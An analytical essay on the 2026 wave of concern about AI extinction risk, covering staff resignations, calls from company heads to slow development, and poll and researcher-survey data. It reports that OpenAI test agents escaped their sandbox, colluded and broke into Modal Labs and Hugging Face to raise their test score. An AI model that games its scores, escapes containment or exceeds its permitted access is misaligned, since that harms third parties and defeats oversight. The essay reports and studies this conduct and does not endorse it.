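Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts new facts that emerged in the spring. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades. On June 4, it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight. It also became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated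 way to pause. The 80 percent figure is Anthropic's own, and a high figure helps advertise Claude.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the July letter

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that work through long tasks without supervision, had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity test. The agents had then broken into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. They broke in to get a higher score on the test.

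Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. The incident therefore has a source other than OpenAI, whereas much of what companies announce about their models comes only from the companies.

A week later, on July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to, but did not want a pause.

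The timing fits the view that concern rose in response to evidence. Nine people told reporters that staff at several companies had met after the July disclosure to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. But Anthropic had already said in June that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI development, and the July statement used nearly the same words. The attack probably led people to sign on to an existing proposal.

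Signing was also fairly safe. An Anthropic researcher who signed was agreeing with his chief executive, and OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. In 2024, by contrast, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter on the right to warn did so anonymously. Many signatures on a statement that management supports are weak evidence that people had been hiding their views, and some people may have signed to please their employers. About 1,200 people had signed by the day after publication and nearly 1,400 by early September, so most signed before they could see how the public would respond.

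Findings from outside investigators then made the incident look worse. OpenAI had brought in researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), summarizing their findings and OpenAI's, reported that over several months more than 1,000 agents had escaped environments meant to isolate them. The agents had communicated with one another, taken on different roles and passed information to later agents. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who worked on the investigation, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover."

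The columnist Andrew Sharp thought such language far too dramatic. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) argued that the agents' behavior had not emerged on its own and that the damage was exceptionally limited. He is right that the attack did little damage. Cotra was more concerned with what the agents had done to get that far and what more capable ones might do. People who agreed on every detail of the attack could still disagree about how alarming it was, because they differed on how far to extrapolate from it.

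### Five days in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, on September 3. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. On September 8, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

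The same day, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years studying how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's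 account.

Soon Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," saying that companies had to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the effort.

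Coxon's central claim was old. Axios pointed out in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent and Musk had put it as high as 20 percent. Amodei had spoken of a 25 percent chance that things would go very badly. The British magazine Prospect thought it odd that a junior researcher could cause such a frenzy by repeating warnings that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out in a 2014 book. Pachocki, who was far more senior, had warned two days before Coxon that safety was falling behind, but that warning had much less effect.

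Two things were somewhat new. Hubinger said flatly, while still working at Anthropic, that the company had no plan for the danger he feared, though he soon added that, according to its own risk report, present systems were very unlikely to gain such power. Amodei, who in July had signed a request for the means to slow down if necessary, said in September that slowing down was necessary.

### How far attention rose

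Views on X give a rough idea of how much more widely Coxon's warning spread than earlier ones. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared it with the resignations of Sharma and of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and criticized its neglect of safety. The table also includes Shumer's essay, using the view count Axios reported in February.

| Warning | Date | Views on X |
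|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma's resignation from Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Shumer's essay on jobs | February 2026 | 56 million in 36 hours |
| Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 110 million by the next day |

Coxon's post got about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's, though the counts cover different periods and a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. But Shumer's essay shows that a warning about AI could already reach tens of millions of people in February if it was about their work, and by September a warning about extinction could reach that many too.

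*America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, found that views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI had also increased more than tenfold, to a record, so interest in the subject was higher than during the open letters of 2023. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on the danger of superhuman AI, said he had sold more copies on the day after Coxon's post than he usually sold in a week. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a safety nonprofit funded mostly by grants, noticed several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000.

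In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also dated the surge in attention to the days after Coxon's post, and thought the chief executives' calls for a slowdown had added to it. They work for the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction, so they may welcome signs that the public is paying attention, but the Wikipedia figures support their account.

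The timing fits poorly with the explanation that people were responding to evidence. Coxon posted seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If that incident had independently led ordinary people to worry about extinction, the Wikipedia article should have had its record in late July. AI company employees, however, did respond within a week.

### Old beliefs, new facts or one another

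The best evidence for the hidden-belief reading comes from Anthropic. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote to colleagues about Coxon's post, according to the New York Times report. Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said people had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist and that there was now "a bit of a dam break." In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned about AI, called Coxon the tipping point for a "preference cascade," in which people reveal views they already held.

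Once a belief becomes popular, people who remember already sharing it may be claiming credit, but in this case there is earlier evidence. Hubinger answered Coxon on the same day, so he had probably estimated the chance of extinction before then. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked about loss of control.

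But much of this belief was already public. Amodei had stated his odds openly, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he recalled working on AI's risks as early as 2016. More than 1,300 employees had signed the July statement. Coxon's colleagues had mainly kept private how bluntly they would state their belief and how little faith they had in their own employers' plans. This part of the surge resembles the East European revolutions, though on a small scale and with much less personal risk.

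Coxon described his concern as a response to evidence. He told NPR that it came from seeing how fast AI systems were improving while nobody knew how to control them safely, and he told the New York Times that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased it. He called the process "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped, so his worry had grown over time until he reached a threshold for acting on it.

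The cascade reading best explains how the warning spread. The New York Times reported that other AI workers took Coxon's cue to speak publicly, and CNN's *Gambling with our lives* reported that his post gained attention after Hubinger endorsed it. In Granovetter's terms, Coxon had a low threshold for speaking, Hubinger needed one other person to speak first, and Steele and Kirsch needed several. Because these thresholds were for speaking, all four may have held the same views privately beforehand.

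The chief executives also spoke within days of one another, but any of them who had favored a slowdown for months would have had a particular reason to keep quiet until a rival spoke. Each company might be safer if all of them slowed down, but one that slowed alone would risk falling behind. Altman had told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, so his agreement with Amodei in September was not a sudden change of mind. It also committed him to little, since he could agree in principle without saying when OpenAI would slow down or by how much.

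Members of the public were clearly reacting to one another and to the coverage. In Miami, a worship leader told the minister Christopher Benek that the danger "feels next level because it's everywhere in the press now." This is nearly the definition of an availability cascade. Parents approached a congressman at a field hockey game to ask what was going on. But the cascade was far from complete. When Patrece Lucas, a counselor in Detroit, sent friends a clip of Coxon on CNN, a few agreed and others thought she was being weird. An executive coach spoke to about a dozen heads of technology companies that week and found that none took the threat to humanity seriously.

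*60 Minutes* had its large audience before anyone reacted to the Alar story, whereas X shows a post to more people as others share and answer it. Much of Coxon's audience therefore came from other people's reactions. Still, many readers learned something new from him. Axios wrote that millions of people had just discovered that leading researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. Readers who found out that the builders of a technology feared it had a sensible reason to become more worried, though they were relying on the researchers' judgment rather than examining the danger themselves.

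The warnings also changed as they reached the public. CNN reported Hubinger's estimate as under 10 percent when he had written that it was over 10 percent, which made him sound calmer. Axios described a larger change in the other direction. Inside AI companies, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, while the Wall Street Journal called the view that it "will" do so a fringe opinion among industry experts. These claims are compatible, but a hurried reader might think Coxon was speaking for people who expect extinction.

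### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg applied Kuran and Sunstein's theory to the episode and concluded that the size of Coxon's audience was no evidence that his claim was more credible than Hinton's or Sharma's. He also thought a cascade was easier to start because many people already distrusted the industry by September. American opinion had turned against data centers in February and March, mainly over local concerns such as electricity prices.

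Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar argument in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He compared earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground. The Hugging Face attack and AI's advances in mathematics had dried out the ground, he argued, and Coxon's happened to be the match that caught. This combines the evidence reading with the cascade reading, since the incidents made the public receptive and people then alarmed one another. It is plausible, but like most accounts of a receptive public, it came after the fact. Nobody seems to have predicted the outcry, and Lambert thought it surprised even experienced commentators.

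Some allies of the Trump administration suggested that nonprofits concerned with AI risk had worked with Coxon on his exit to win favorable regulation. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also asked advocacy groups to spread the word, which Lambert considered normal, but he saw opportunistic work with the media rather than a mass political campaign. Coxon said that he had consulted others who had left AI companies but that the decision was his own, and that nobody could manufacture such a response. Leike and Sharma had similar sympathizers but drew far smaller audiences, so help from campaigners cannot fully explain the attention Coxon received.

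### The case that the September debate was overblown

Sharp also thought the public should stop deferring to AI researchers, whom he considered an ideological community with little experience of the world outside San Francisco. He recalled that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI had thought the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that it turned out to be fairly harmless. He argued that people would be able to intervene. For instance, launching nuclear weapons requires several people to act, and large banks keep backups disconnected from other networks.

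Past false alarms are a good reason to discount a particular speaker's forecasts, but warnings that proved right count too. People had also worried that AI agents might slip out of their developers' control, and in 2026 some did. Sharp's point about safeguards is stronger because it addresses how a catastrophe would occur. It gives a reason to doubt that one could happen quickly by a known route. It does less to answer the fear that future systems will find routes their developers have not thought of, which is hard to test.

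Lambert accepted that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of AI company employees shared his views, though he was not sure they were a majority. But he thought many of them were out of touch, especially at Anthropic, which he said had a "religious energy." He thought complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing, and considered biological risks and attacks on infrastructure more serious. He added that researchers who had been right about AI's progress for years might still be wrong about what came next.

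This weakens the usual presumption that well-informed people are not copying others. Marks wrote that the more senior the AI company employee, the more concerned. But senior employees have also spent the longest among colleagues who share their assumptions, and companies may promote people who fit in, so their concern may be weaker evidence than their knowledge and how much they have to lose would suggest. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes how such pressure could work in hiring. Amodei tells new recruits to let other companies know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Mowshowitz pointed out that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

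Critics of the industry complained that reporters had hardly consulted them. The linguist Emily Bender told Prospect that the news believed people inside AI companies too readily, whether they were enthusiastic or afraid, and confined other experts to a "sceptics box." Prospect described a BBC interviewer who could only say "Wow" when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable." Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned that rules built around a fantasy of the future would leave today's powerful companies alone.

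An availability cascade should push opposing views out of public discussion, so the complaint fits the theory. But these views were only partly excluded. Sharp and Lambert both published within ten days, and Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* in Scientific American reported security experts' view that the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic. Newspapers did take their main question from the AI companies. Most coverage was about how likely extinction was, while critics like Bender wanted to discuss who held power over the technology now.

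### October to December

Concern within the industry continued after September. In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that what he had to say had become "something of a cliché." According to Mowshowitz, Robinson worried less about extinction than about everyday carelessness. Robinson wrote that people needed to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about the companies' culture. His resignation shows how much easier it had become to resign after others had done so. It also added an account from someone with direct knowledge of how OpenAI assessed its models, whose complaint did not depend on any forecast.

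The main new evidence came on November 5 from four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, as measured by well-specified tests, mostly because AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. Later that month, OpenAI published richer data on its own work and found only a small increase in speed on a similar measure.

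The warnings nevertheless became more urgent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had refused to sign away his right to criticize the company, wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, would happen in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board in September, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones called this timetable an outlier even among people who fear AI, most of whom thought extreme risks were more likely a few years away.

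OpenAI's modest result should have calmed people somewhat if concern simply followed measurements. But METR's finding was not the only news. That month an Anthropic mathematician also claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The people most alarmed also knew one another well. Christiano is married to Cotra, who wrote in November that some evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year. METR takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to their employees. So the November warnings were not fully independent of one another. Cotra said the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

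It is harder to tell how long the wider public stayed interested. Robinson appeared on a popular podcast, New York Magazine put researchers who had quit on its cover, and protesters gathered at Anthropic on November 19, the day its shares began trading. These events show that journalists and activists were still interested, but not how many ordinary people were still reading about extinction. AI-related shares also fell sharply after the Democrats won the midterm elections, but NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* attributed the fall to investors' fears that politicians would restrict data centers.

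On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. He still thought a full halt was neither possible nor desirable. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become.

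Critics on both sides found fault with the essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Anthropic's October prospectus had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and that nobody outside the company could check the original date. Anthropic had also released new models on November 9. Lifland works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he called the essay a step in the right direction, but he thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China.

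### Whether companies gain from alarm

When Hubinger gave his estimate, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Some people thought his post was a blunder. Others called it fear marketing, because saying that a product might end humanity implies that it is extremely powerful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear so that it could write rules to suit itself.

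This suspicion doesn't fit the researchers well. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. His post called both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, irresponsible, which was an odd way to promote either company. It is also not clear that fear sells AI. Erez Kaminski, whose company sells software to medical-device manufacturers, said that about half of his customers brought up anxieties about AI in calls that week.

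Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day because a major index was adding it. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors were rewarding caution.

The evidence of self-interest is stronger for lobbying. In October, somebody leaked a draft federal law that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The podcast host Rob Wiblin complained in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the law would make it extremely hard for the government to stop a company from training a dangerous model. It would also override many state laws on AI. In September, the New York legislator Alex Bores had similarly criticized OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

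The economist Alex Tabarrok defended the companies against the charge that they were writing their own rules. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he argued that industries capture their regulators slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI was public and most people were wary of the industry. The leaked draft weakens this defense, because Anthropic had been promoting it privately. One of the company's lobbyists later promised to revise the draft.

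A company that calls for restraint in public and lobbies against strict limits in private resembles a person who falsifies a preference. But a company's lobbyists and researchers may want different things. Hubinger can sincerely fear extinction while his employer protects its freedom to train new models. The lobbying is therefore a good reason to distrust the companies' promises to slow down, but a much weaker reason to doubt that their researchers are afraid.

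## What polls and anonymous surveys show about concern over AI

Signatures, resignations and view counts cover only people who chose to speak out or look. Polls also reach people who did neither, and a few pollsters have asked Americans the same question about AI for years. Their results provide some record of private opinion before each surge, which nobody has for Love Canal. But as Our World in Data notes, comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, and few surveys were taken close to the events of 2023 and 2026.

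### The public in 2023

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, an American organization that surveys a standing panel of adults. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports answers since 2021 to a question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The last two columns of the table show the share who were more concerned than excited in two age groups, and come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

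| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

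The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do, so only the last five rows are strictly comparable. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. On balance, the newly concerned came mostly from people with mixed feelings, whose share fell by ten points, and partly from enthusiasts, whose share fell by five. Concern rose by a similar amount in every age group, from 13 points among adults under 30 to 16 among those over 50. The first survey began 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second ended more than four months after the pause letter. Anything that happened in between could have caused the rise, including people's first experience with chatbots and the headlines about extinction.

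If headlines were responsible for the rise in concern, it should have been largest among people who had heard the most about AI. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* groups the 11,201 people in its 2023 survey by how much they had heard. The concerned share rose from 31 to 47 percent among those who had heard a lot, and slightly more, from 39 to 58 percent, among those who had heard only a little. Concern rose in both groups, so the increase does not simply reflect more people hearing about AI. This is a rough test, because some people moved from one group to the other between surveys, and those who have heard a lot include many who use AI and like it.

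Since 2023, the national figure has held steady, but concern rose by another 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Worry about jobs may partly explain the rise. In June 2026, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024.

### Fear that AI will end the human race

Pew's question covers everything from privacy to self-driving cars. The polling company YouGov asks more narrowly how concerned Americans are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race." YouGov first used this question in April 2023, in a survey of 20,810 adults, and repeated it that November (YouGov 2023). MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov published two more results in 2025.

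| Survey | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points in the 20 months after the pause letter, too large a drop to be chance. It then rose by six points in early 2025, but this rise is less certain because it is only just larger than the margin of error for comparing two samples of about 1,100. No open letter on the scale of 2023's accompanied the rise. Answers to other questions also became more negative in the same months, and the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society grew from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025.

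YouGov's first survey came after the pause letter, so it is unclear whether the 46 percent who said they were concerned was a jump or the usual level. The wording is also ambiguous, because people may say they are concerned if they think extinction is likely, or if they think it is very unlikely but would be terrible.

In early 2026, YouGov asked instead whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 percent were. Anyone concerned that AI would do so should also have said yes to this question, so unless people answered inconsistently, concern about extinction from AI was probably no higher than it had been the previous June.

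People who say they know more about AI seem to worry more about extinction. In late 2024, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. In Pew's survey, however, people who had heard the most about AI were less concerned about AI in daily life than those who had heard a little. Both can be true, since someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still fear what its successors could do. But respondents in the 2024 survey rated their own knowledge, and those who read a lot about extinction may count that as knowing a great deal about AI.

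### Before and after the summer of 2026

Pew's latest survey of concern and excitement about AI ended on June 28, 2026, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It can serve as a baseline for 2026 but cannot show how opinion changed after the disclosure.

Pollsters asked about the pace of AI before and after the summer. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five such polls. The table adds one from February, reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and one from May, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the size of the February sample.

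| Poll | Date in 2026 | People surveyed | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| Pew | February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov | May | not given | AI is developing too fast | 71% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% |
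| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

The Economist and YouGov found 71 percent in May and again in October, after the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' calls to slow down. The October figure covers only registered voters, which could hide a small change. AP-NORC's 64 percent in late September is also close to Pew's 63 percent in February, though Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did.

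Poll results varied more with question wording than they changed over the summer. CBS and Quinnipiac both asked in the second half of September whether companies should slow down or stop, and their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac's options mentioned the need to evaluate safety, and 30 percent of its respondents wanted companies to stop, compared with 12 percent for CBS. A reader who compared the CBS poll with Pew's February poll would wrongly conclude that people had become less concerned during the September surge.

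The gap between Democrats and Republicans may have widened. In January, Fox News found that 64 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was moving too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found 76 and 54 percent. The questions differ, so the larger gap may come from their wording. But a real split would fit with President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September, and with Kuran and Sunstein's expectation that when groups distrust each other, an alarm will spread through one and not the other.

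Several measures had worsened before the summer. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30 to 20 percent.

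The best evidence from outside the United States is a single survey. Public First conducted it for Politico on September 13–15, days after Coxon's post, polling more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that 45 to 51 percent in each country wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, and that 55 to 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. An average of 12 percent thought this almost certain. Without an earlier survey, it is impossible to tell how that week's warnings changed opinion.

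### How much people care

It takes no effort to agree with a worry that a pollster describes. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

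These figures imply that only about 2 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI among their top two issues. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI must have had other reasons, and concern about jobs is an obvious possibility.

Some people who call extinction likely may not hold that view firmly. Android Central described a Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025 in which most Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity, but 61 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a less intelligent machine could still do terrible harm, but they suggest that many people were reacting to each statement as it came up. In the spring, YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of words to describe their feelings about AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious"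 and 47 percent chose "concerned."

Answers about government have the same weakness. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and respondents could call any number of goals important. The poll shows that few Americans are indifferent to losing control of AI, but not what they would give up to prevent it. In 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

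### Which readings fit the public

Pew's surveys are useful for comparing private opinion before and after a surge of concern, because until mid-2024 its panel answered entirely online, so respondents had no interviewer to impress.

In those private answers, the share who were mostly concerned rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, from about 38 percent. It would have stayed near 38 percent if people had only been hiding their concern or pretending to be alarmed, so the rise mostly reflects people who changed their minds. Hidden concern still accounts for much of the concern in August, because roughly three in four of those who were mostly concerned then would already have said so in December, unless many people moved in the opposite direction.

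Pew's figures alone don't show whether people copied each other's views or responded to the same evidence, but some details favor the second explanation. Opinion shifted by similar amounts across age groups and among people who had heard a lot or a little about AI, and it didn't shift back when the letters dropped out of the news. According to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026. Beliefs that people merely copied should be easy to upset in such a period. Americans could also try chatbots for themselves, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that they were using AI more while their opinion of it grew worse.

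Fear of extinction from AI was more like a cascade. Nobody can test that risk by using a chatbot, so most people must have picked up the fear from others. The share of people who reported it fell by ten points after the headlines of spring 2023, though ordinary forgetting could also explain the drop.

The September 2026 surge seems to have changed what Americans paid attention to more than their opinions about the pace of AI. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk rose more than tenfold, but the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same as in the spring. The hidden-belief reading fits in that most people already held the concern, but there is no sign that they had been afraid to express it. Many probably had an opinion but no occasion to mention it, since AI was a low priority for them.

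The cascade reading may still be right about fear of extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans in mid-September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Asking YouGov's extinction question again with its original wording would show whether that fear had grown, but all five surveys in the table had ended by July 2025.

### What researchers said anonymously

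The best series of surveys of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace, who wrote *Beyond fire alarms*, led all four surveys, which went to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) states that its questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts conducted the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes that survey.

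The table gives respondents' estimates of the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5%* | – |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | – |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 18.3% |

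The asterisk marks a different question, which asked respondents in 2016 to divide 100 percentage points among five possible outcomes of machines surpassing people. They gave 5 to "extremely bad," with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts also gave many questions to only some of its respondents. About 150 people answered the extinction question in 2022, and 1,321 did in 2023.

The means are much higher than the medians because some researchers gave very high numbers. In the 2024 survey, across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

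The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 may reflect a modest change. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small share raise their estimates. The mean rose by only two points. The lower response rate may also have changed who took part.

Researchers changed their minds much more about when powerful AI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be. AI Impacts asked them when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters appeared, the date moved 12 years closer, while the typical estimate of the danger stayed at 5 percent.

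A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is not necessarily alarmed and may not want AI to slow down. In December 2024, AI Impacts also asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Some 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Since 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, at least 17 percent must have done so without choosing a slower pace. The share that chose a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 percent in a year.

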